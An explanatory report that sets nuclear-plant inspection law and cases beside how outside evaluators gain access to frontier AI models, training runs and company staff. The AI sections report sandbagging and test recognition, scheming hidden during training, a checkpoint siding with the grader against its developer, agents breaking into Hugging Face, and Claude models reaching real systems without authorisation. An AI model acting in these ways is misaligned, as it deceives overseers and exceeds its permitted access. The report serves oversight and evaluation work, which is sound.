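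### What refusal would cost

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law behind these rules, makes it illegal to operate a reactor without a licence. Under Section 186, the NRC can revoke a licence if the company breaks the Act or the NRC's regulations, including the rule on access. In urgent cases, the NRC can order a plant to shut down at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

The NRC can also impose fines. Section 234 of the Act set a maximum of $100,000 for each violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Inflation adjustments have since more than tripled that maximum. A shutdown would usually cost the company more. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the company would lose $960,000 in sales each day while still paying its staff and debts.

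A sensible plant manager would not risk that to keep an inspector out of a pump room. A company with something to hide has more reason to let the inspector in and give an incomplete account of what is there.

### The duty to tell the truth

Inspectors depend on the company's account because they cannot watch everything. In a brochure for nuclear workers, the NRC acknowledges that its inspectors see only a sample of a plant's daily activities.

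The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9) requires the information that a company gives the NRC, and the records that the company has to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A misleading omission can therefore break the rule, and so can a false maintenance record that no inspector has asked to see. Lying to a federal agency about something material is also a crime, usually with a maximum sentence of five years.

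The rule also requires companies to volunteer some information. If a company identifies something with a significant implication for public health and safety or national security, it must tell the NRC's regional office within two working days, unless another reporting rule already covers it. But according to FindLaw's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, a company breaks this part of the rule only if it has itself identified the information as significant. If its engineers see a stain on a pipe and wrongly decide that it is harmless, this provision does not require them to report it.

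### Private conversations with workers

Workers may know about problems that do not appear in the records. Part 19 of the NRC's regulations lets inspectors speak privately with workers about radiation protection and other matters covered by the rules. Under the NRC's *Consultation with workers during inspections*, inspectors decide how much private conversation an effective inspection needs, so a manager cannot insist on sitting in. Workers can also approach inspectors privately during an inspection, in person or in writing, about a past or present condition they believe led to a violation.

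Company representatives may accompany inspectors during other parts of an inspection. If the workers have authorised their own representative, the NRC requires the company to let that person accompany inspectors when they examine physical working conditions. Workers can also request an inspection in writing and ask the NRC to leave their names off the copy it gives the company.

The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.7 and section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act (42 U.S.C. 5851) forbid companies to punish workers for raising safety concerns. Both protect employees who report a possible violation to the NRC or to their employer, testify about one, or refuse to do something illegal after telling the employer why. The law also covers people who work for a plant's contractors and subcontractors.

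The NRC's rule also prohibits employment contracts and legal settlements that would stop or discourage a worker from giving information to the NRC. A company may ask a departing engineer to protect its trade secrets, but it cannot use that promise to hide a safety problem from the regulator.

If a company retaliates, the NRC can fine it or take action against its licence, but cannot give the worker's job back. For that, the worker has to complain to the Department of Labor. Imagine that a plant dismisses a welder on 1 March for telling a resident inspector about skipped tests. The welder has 180 days, until 28 August, to file a complaint, under the statute as given in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. (OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, is the part of the department that investigates such complaints.)

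The department should finish its investigation within 30 days and decide the case within 90, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Nuclear Whistleblower FAQ*. The process allows for a public hearing. The welder must show that the report to the inspector contributed to the dismissal. The company can still win if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the welder anyway.

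If the department has not issued a final decision within a year, the welder can take the case to a federal court. A successful complaint can bring reinstatement with seniority restored, back pay with interest, compensation for other harm, and legal costs. These are strong remedies, but the welder may have to live without a salary while waiting, and colleagues will see how long it takes.

### Publication by default

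The NRC normally publishes its inspection reports. On 31 August 2026 it sent one to the Palisades plant in Michigan, where inspectors had found two violations of very low safety significance, graded green, the lowest level on a scale that rises through white and yellow to red. The inspectors had finished their work on 20 March and discussed the results with the company on 12 August. In the covering letter, Ziolkowski (2026, *Palisades Nuclear Plant*) gave the company 30 days to contest the violations or their significance, and notified it that the NRC would make the report and any reply public.

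The company heard the findings before the public did and could correct mistakes, but it had no veto. If it disagreed, readers could see both the finding and the objection. The report did not appear until more than five months after the inspection ended.

Under 10 CFR 2.390, a company that wants the NRC to withhold a trade secret from the public must mark the information and submit a sworn statement explaining why it is confidential and what harm its release would do. The NRC then considers whether the company has kept the information secret, whether it is available elsewhere, and whether publication would seriously damage the company's competitive position.

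Even if a company's information qualifies for withholding, the NRC can release it when the public's need to understand a decision outweighs the harm to the company. If the NRC rejects a request to withhold information, it must explain why and normally give the company at least 30 days' notice before publishing it. The NRC also withholds details of weaknesses in a plant's physical security, because publishing them could help an attacker.

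### Keeping inspectors independent

Inspectors who spend years at one plant learn how it works, but they may also come to like its staff and trust what they are told. The NRC tries to reduce this risk by limiting how long resident inspectors stay at any one plant. The limit was seven years until September 2025, when the commission approved an increase to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The count restarts when an inspector moves to another plant.

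Residents also spend at least a week a year inspecting a different site, under the NRC manual *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*. Their managers watch them at work at least once a year, if practicable, and assess their objectivity in each annual review. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from partiality and antagonism towards a company. Senior managers ask companies for their views of the NRC's inspectors, which can expose an inspector who bullies people but also lets a company complain about one who is merely thorough. The manual therefore tells managers to check whether a complaint is valid before acting on it.

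Most plants have two resident inspectors, and the NRC has generally assigned three to sites with three reactors. Having more than one makes it less likely that one inspector's friendships or blind spots will shape everything the NRC hears about a plant.

Other rules cover money and personal ties. The NRC bars certain employees, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning particular securities. It also considers an inspector's impartiality open to question if the inspector's brother is an officer of the company or the inspector worked there within the past year. Resident inspectors must tell their managers about existing relationships with plant staff, and the NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees. But it does not expect them to avoid the local church or a child's sports club just because plant employees may be there.

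The companies pay for much of this work, because Congress requires the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees. They owe the fees by law and cannot withhold them when they dislike a report. The NRC sets the resident inspectors' salaries and assignments, and no plant can dismiss an inspector.

Under section 235 of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2283), anyone who forcibly assaults, impedes or intimidates an inspector because of the inspector's work faces the same penalties as for assaulting a federal officer. These can reach 20 years in prison if the attacker uses a dangerous weapon or causes an injury. If someone kills an inspector at work, or because of that work, the federal penalties for murder or manslaughter apply.

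Inspectors have weaker protection against retaliation by their own employer, the NRC. The whistleblower statute that protects plant workers lists the NRC as a covered employer, but in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity from complaints under it. Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, brought the case, accusing the NRC of retaliating against him for raising safety concerns.

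### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency systems to keep the fuel from overheating.

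The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse throughout the years the hole was forming, and there were warning signs. Rust-coloured particles kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors, and workers repeatedly had to clean boric acid off cooling equipment. The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself, later found that inspectors had access to an April 2000 plant report describing deposits on the reactor lid but had not followed it up.

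An NRC task force reported in September 2002 that the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had not put together information it already had about the plant's condition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in 2004 and noted that the NRC had consistently regarded the operator as a good performer. The inspectors could go almost anywhere in the plant, but they did not recognise the importance of what they saw, and they relied on a company that had given the NRC inaccurate information.

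The NRC came close to finding the hole earlier. In autumn 2001, after other plants had discovered cracked nozzles, its staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The Inspector General found that the NRC's decision was strongly influenced by its wish to limit the financial harm to the company. The high cost of a shutdown makes companies obey inspectors, but in this case it also made the NRC reluctant to order one.

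Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, a record for the agency, and the company agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC. The NRC accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. It required more thorough inspections of reactor lids at similar plants, trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, and told them to look harder at problems that plants had left unresolved for years.

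In 2005 the NRC revised its manual to emphasise that inspectors should not track or chart minor issues, presumably to keep them from building a case out of trivia. The 2025 edition repeats the instruction, which fits poorly with the earlier reforms because a single clogged filter is a minor issue, but the repeated clogging at Davis-Besse mattered.

### Retaliation at Millstone

Northeast Utilities, which ran the three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut, had a record of punishing employees who raised safety concerns. In 1993 the NRC fined the company $100,000 for its treatment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported problems with safety instruments. At the price assumed above, a large reactor could produce $100,000 worth of electricity in two and a half hours.

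Another engineer, George Galatis, spent years trying to get the company to deal with a problem at Millstone's oldest reactor. Workers refuelling it routinely moved all of its fuel into a cooling pool at once, although the plant's safety documents did not support this as a normal practice. Galatis said he was harassed for raising the issue, and in August 1995 he petitioned the NRC. The Inspector General found that NRC staff had known about the practice for years but had not realised it conflicted with those documents. *Time* magazine put Galatis's story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut.

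That autumn, an NRC review group reported that Millstone had long had an unhealthy working environment that did not tolerate dissent. The group also criticised the NRC's handling of workers' complaints. Federal law had banned retaliation against nuclear workers since 1978, but Millstone's workers had to enforce that protection one case at a time against an employer that could afford to lose.

In October 1996 the NRC went further and ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to hire an independent organisation to check that the plan worked. The company chose and paid Little Harbor Consultants, but the NRC had to approve the choice, and the consultants reported to both the NRC and the company. They interviewed workers, followed individual complaints and assessed whether people felt free to speak.

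The NRC's commissioners also required their own vote before any Millstone reactor could restart. Northeast Utilities now had a strong financial reason to satisfy the consultants, since treating its workers badly could keep the plant closed. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, while the oldest never reopened. The NRC stopped requiring the consultants in 1999. That year the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including giving the NRC false information about reactor operators' training, and agreed to pay $10 million.

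### Fewer inspection hours

The government can also weaken its own inspections. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, and the next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. In March 2026 the commission voted to make its routine inspections shorter or less frequent. This change, together with earlier and proposed ones, will reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC previously required about 2,000 hours a year at each site, so a cut of that size would leave roughly 1,240.

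Each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors, who will take over some work from visiting specialists. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) directs Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff to train the residents for this work as needed. The team that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems will have two fewer members and visit only every three years. The NRC will also record fewer findings of very low safety significance.

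The NRC argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections take a lot of time but find very little. This is a reasonable case for moving inspectors to more important work. But few findings can also mean that inspectors are missing problems, as they did at Davis-Besse. An NRC employee said that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants themselves had missed (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, compared the risk to Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems.

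An NRC proposal from July 2026 would rewrite parts of the regulations that contain the rules on access, accurate information and retaliation, though its main subject is reactor licensing. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Anyone who copies wording from these rules into a contract should check that it is still current.

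The commission has asked its staff to assess the combined effect of the inspection changes, with a target date of December 2028. The staff will then review the NRC's agreement with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's private inspection body. If safety declines significantly in the meantime, the staff are authorised to adjust the inspection programme again.

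## Deciding how much access an evaluation needs

External evaluators of AI usually have to request and justify each kind of access, whereas American law gives nuclear inspectors access to a whole plant before they know what they are looking for. A good way to prepare a request is to write down the claim under test, work out what evidence would show that it is false, and ask whether the company could have selected or altered that evidence. METR followed a similar order in July 2026 when it set out how outsiders could investigate AI agents that had acted against human intentions, starting with the questions and then covering the access that answering them might require.

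An evaluator can check some claims about a released chatbot through a chat window, but needs the training records to check claims about training. To test a claim that the model cannot do some dangerous task, an evaluator needs a version that does not refuse to try. If the company claims that staff read every alert within a day, an evaluator needs to see the logs and probably talk to some of the staff.

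The access needed also depends on the type of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessors who test a safety claim with their own methods from those who give a company extra capacity for its internal tests. OpenAI describes a third arrangement, in which outsiders review the company's methods and evidence. It chose this for some large worst-case experiments because few organisations outside the major AI companies could run them. Reviewers need much less access to the model and can still point out gaps, but they depend on the company's account of its own experiments.

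### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Working days |
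|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning traces, training checkpoints, versions without safeguards | Standing instructions to the model, dangerous topics in the training data, performance of safety filters, attestations about internal tests | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings for tools and data access | At least 20 |
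| AL3 | Internal activity of the model, custom training methods, the safety filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

At AL1, evaluators have query access, also called black-box access, meaning they can send the model prompts and read its outputs. They can also read its reasoning traces, the working it writes out before it answers. Versions without safeguards include a model never trained to refuse harmful requests, and one without the separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. Training checkpoints are copies of the model that the company saved at different points in training. An attestation is a company's formal statement that a fact is true, for instance that its internal tests did not contradict the evaluator's.

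AL2, or grey-box access, lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own examples and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. At AL3, or white-box access, they can also examine and change the model's internal calculations while it runs. The company can provide AL3 access through a controlled interface, without handing over the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy.

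Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could offer AL2 today, but in practice evaluators have often had even less access than AL1. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public information and, as of January 2026, had found no external evaluator with white-box access to a closed model (one whose weights the company keeps private).

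More of one kind of access does not always make up for too little of another. A thousand pages of internal reports are of little use to an evaluator with five days to read them. An evaluator who knows everything about the training data may still miss a hidden behaviour that only examining the model's internal activity would reveal.

A contract should list the items it grants rather than just name an access level, because the level names already have more than one meaning. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels but puts raw reasoning traces and the model's standing instructions in AL2. An evaluator who signed for "AL1 access" under that definition would get neither.

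### One claim at each level

A company might claim that its new model cannot break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. To test this, Harrow, the invented nonprofit from the first section, could build a practice network and have the model try to break into it. The result could be a false negative, which misses an ability the model has, or a false positive, which reports an ability the model lacks in practice.

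- With only a public account, Harrow finds that the model refuses to try. This shows that the refusals held up against Harrow's prompts, but not whether the model could do the job if it tried, so the risk of a false negative is high. The model is also already on sale.
- At AL1, Harrow can use a version that does not refuse. A single break-in would disprove the claim, provided the practice network was realistic. If Harrow left an easy way in, or the model had seen the solution during training, the result would be a false positive. Failure proves less, because the model may have had poor tools or too few attempts. Reasoning traces can help here by showing whether it misread an error message or remarked that it was probably in a test.
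- At AL2, Harrow can fine-tune the model to check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. It can also compare its methods with the company's and copy whatever worked better. Log-probabilities give precise results on questions with short answers, but they help less with a break-in that takes hundreds of steps.
- At AL3, Harrow can search the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises tests, check whether the training data contained similar networks, and read the company's transcripts for successes that nobody reported. It can then rule out more explanations for a failure. It still cannot prove that no better method exists, and it may misread the internal signs in either direction.

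An evaluator who makes too few attempts can miss something the model does only rarely. If the model breaks in once in every 200 attempts, on average, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.995 to the power of 50, or about 78%, so Harrow would probably see no break-ins in 50 attempts. Harrow would need about 600 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. A criminal with a stolen account might well make that many, so a company that gives evaluators only a week and a low usage limit can unintentionally produce a reassuring result.

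*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested ways to detect models that had been built to underperform. Changing the prompts was unreliable, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the models' full ability. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been built to underperform. If Harrow sees a score jump after fine-tuning, it has learned something about what the model can do, but it should not conclude from the jump alone that the model was underperforming deliberately.

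Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators now need white-box access because models can detect when they are being tested. This is a strong argument for white-box access when evaluating claims about how a model behaves unobserved. It is weaker for Harrow's claim if the model has already broken into the network at AL1, since deeper access would not change the answer.

### Inside the training run

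Even an evaluator with deep access to a finished model may not learn how it came to behave as it does. In July 2026 Apollo Research called for outsiders to assess training runs as well. It was mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model might scheme visibly halfway through training and then learn to hide it, so that tests of the final version would find nothing.

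Apollo's proposal has three tiers, which MINT Research describes in a summary of recent work on AI oversight:

1. In checkpoint evaluations, evaluators test versions of the model from partway through training. They can see a behaviour appear or fade, but only on the tasks they set.
2. In data evaluations, they examine the examples, practice tasks and scoring rules that the company used, and then records of what the model did. This can show whether the model cheated in its real training and earned a reward for it.
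3. In process reviews, they examine what the company's staff noticed during training and how they responded. Staff who see alarming reasoning might train the model on more pleasant-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but enough of them could teach the model to hide the problem.

Apollo has tried the first tier on checkpoints from an OpenAI training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This shows that checkpoints can differ a lot, but the behaviour became more common as training went on, so the result does not confirm Apollo's fear that warning signs disappear before release.

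Training records are among a company's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. This work can happen during training, so it need not delay a release. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the software nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated how evaluators could query a private training dataset without access to the model or to sensitive data.

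Outsiders cannot investigate the causes of an incident without some access of this kind. The investigators who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in agreed to a scope that excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training.

### Confidence in a whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades how much confidence an audit deserves. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend partly on access, but also on how much the auditors take on trust and how much of the company they examine.

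At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the organisation. Auditors at AAL-3 and AAL-4 would assume still less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

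A high grade on one scale does not guarantee a high grade on another. Harrow could have AL3 access to one model and still take the company's word about which other models its staff use internally. Its report might be excellent on the model but reach no higher than AAL-1 for the company as a whole. The reverse problem arises if auditors interview managers and read board papers but test the model only through a public account.

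| Scale | What it grades | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 to AL3 | The access and time an evaluator has for testing a model | Whether the rest of the company is safe |
| Apollo's three tiers | How far an evaluator can see into one training run | How the company uses the finished model |
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | How much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve | The exact tools and records a given test needs |

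In a negotiation, the access levels are most useful as a checklist for the contract, and Apollo's tiers are most useful for any claim about training. The assurance levels belong in the report, so that readers can see how much the evaluator had to assume. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. If the company gives the model new tools a week after Harrow's test, Harrow's finding may no longer apply.

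### The case for limits

Companies fear leaks, and some have happened. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. More limited access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

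A mistake by an evaluator can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents, reported in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, and they reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment. An evaluator who asks for a model without safeguards should expect to be asked where it will run.

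Providing access also takes staff time. Someone has to set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often while the company is preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to reduce negotiation and having one employee coordinate each evaluation.

Hurel and colleagues give the most detailed reply on security in a May 2026 report for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They wrote it after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They rate kinds of access as high, medium or low risk for problems such as model theft, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends.

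Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could tamper with the model itself. They rate queries among the least risky overall, but still as a high risk for attempts to get around safeguards. These ratings do not support a simple rule that outsiders may query a model but never look inside. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical, so a company that refuses access because of a "high" rating should explain how the threat applies to the evaluation in question.

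For most risks, the report recommends technical, procedural and contractual controls. Companies are responsible for the technical ones, such as accounts that expire automatically and secure environments that data cannot leave. Companies and evaluators share responsibility for nearly all the others, including security training, prompt notice of a breach and the destruction of data afterwards. Oddly, the list of controls has no separate entry for tampering with the model, the main danger of the riskiest kind of access, though it does recommend isolated environments for fine-tuning.

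Evaluators have their own safeguards. The system METR described in February 2026 sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even in private conversation. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions about confidential work, and outside experts check METR's security at least once a year.

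These measures did not prevent two security incidents in the following months, which METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, using an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account for public models, and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. METR had received the credits for free, with no spending limit, and normally used so many that nobody noticed at first.

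In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool that could access a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database wasn't supposed to contain anything sensitive, but it held some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the hackers never discovered it and that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

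A company could fairly cite the May incident in a negotiation, because confidential data was in the wrong place and an outsider had to point it out. But neither incident involved a model's weights or internals, so they are better evidence about routine security than about the dangers of white-box access. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and added spending alerts where it could. An evaluator can offer such measures in a contract, and a company can ask to see them working before it grants access. Companies have similar lapses. Hurel and colleagues mention an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance on training data open to anyone.

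If a company controls access by recording every session and reviewing the prompts, it sees the evaluator's test questions. Those questions could then end up in the training data of its next model, by accident or on purpose, and that model would score well on a test it had been trained on.

### A test that hides the questions and the model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners published a method they called double-blind evaluation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts.

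The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was small and cheap and which Google had released the year before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested it with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

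Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The company prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares the prompts and the code for the test.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
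3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed digital fingerprint of its software, which shows whether it is running the programs they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, and may black out the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. An automated check confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
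7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

The sixth step matters most because encryption stops the machine's owner from looking in, but would not stop Google's own code from copying the prompts and sending them out. The approved functions cannot send anything, so the evaluator can accept code it cannot read.

The AILuminate test ran on a Google Cloud machine that used Intel technology to encrypt its main memory and had a single NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's earlier measurements of the chip. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the computing.

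The pilot fell short of the design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. First, Google could not easily rewrite the model's code to use only public software, so some of the code was covered by neither inspection nor the automated check, which AVERI knew and accepted. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its published source and confirm that they got an identical copy. Third, the evaluators relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the enclave's fingerprint.

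The last gap is awkward because an enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud's owner, and Google owned both the cloud and the model. It may also be the easiest to close. The security firm NCC Group examined Google's enclave system in 2025, and the firm's *Public Report* notes that the system was by then connected to an independent verification service from Intel.

The pilot is a technical form of managed access, an arrangement that lets nuclear inspectors answer their question while the host conceals unrelated secrets. Google hid the weights, but AVERI could still see how the model responded to prompts that were new to it. This was real progress from a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's institute used an old public model and a public dataset, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which makes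 the software that coordinated both trials.

But the question was narrow and needed only query access. The seven steps don't prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones Google's customers use, so an evaluator would also want an attestation of that. The largest models need many chips working together, which the partners have not yet tried. Enclaves might eventually allow deeper access too. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a proposal by the Brussels organisation Pour Demain to let evaluators examine some of a model's internal activity inside an enclave.

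AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the results, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore knows that the method can work, but not how the model performed. An enclave also helps little with claims about a company's conduct. If Harrow wants to know why engineers ignored a warning during training, it will have to read their messages and talk to them.

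## Working inside the company: premises, systems and staff

External evaluators who work inside a company can read its internal messages, follow leads across records and ask engineers what happened. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research explained why tests of a finished model cannot replace this access. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

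Evaluators who work inside a company may still see only what it has agreed to show them. Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A negotiator therefore has to settle who comes in and for how long, which systems they can use, whom they can talk to, who sets the questions, what stays off limits and who can end the work.

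### The arrangements of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team employee-level access of the kind it had pledged in September, according to the broadcaster CNA.

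On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a research lab that studies what happens inside AI models. Two of the four published their own accounts of the terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Engagement | Team and time | Access | Main limits |
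|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | 3 people, 6 days over three visits | About 1,300 records of agents' work, the agents' message board, nine researchers | Seven questions; no direct use of OpenAI's data systems; nothing on how the behaviour arose in training |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 people; the pledge was for "ongoing" access | Office space, company hardware, internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
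| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Relevant code and data, training results, checkpoints, authorised staff | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Nothing outside that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI decides on any further access |
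| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Models' internal activity during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### Who comes in, and for how long

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds for keeping someone out. An open-ended veto is riskier, as Iran showed when it rejected experienced nuclear inspectors. An evaluator should ask the company to refuse people only on listed grounds, give a reason for each refusal and answer by a fixed date.

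Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which organisations to invite, which has led experts to question the evaluators' independence. Goodfire's position is especially awkward because, according to a report in The Information relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it looks more like extra internal testing than an outside check.

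The Hugging Face investigation shows that the length of a visit can matter a great deal. METR and Redwood originally agreed to two days on site, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts (records of individual agents' actions and reasoning), which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions and noted gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back for two days from 5 August and another two from 15 August.

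On the last visit, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR estimated that it now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. OpenAI deserves credit for reopening the work, but the investigators had no right to return. A contract could provide that right, for instance by granting five more days if a draft report identifies missing data that could change its conclusions.

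### Computers and systems

Embedded evaluators generally work on the company's computers. Anthropic gives METR company hardware, OpenAI supplies devices to Transluce, and Apollo must work on OpenAI's machines, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Using company computers makes leaks less likely, but the company can usually monitor them. Evaluators should therefore ask to keep their interview notes and drafts somewhere the company cannot read them.

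Evaluators' ability to search the company's systems themselves matters. METR could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems in the summer, so it had to request each additional dataset. OpenAI granted several of these requests. But evaluators who work this way have to know or guess that a record exists before they can ask for it, and the company can see from each request which lead they are following.

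METR also could not question the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Employee-level access would not have solved this problem. An evaluator who may need to investigate incidents should ask the company in advance to preserve the models and records involved and provide a secure way to examine them.

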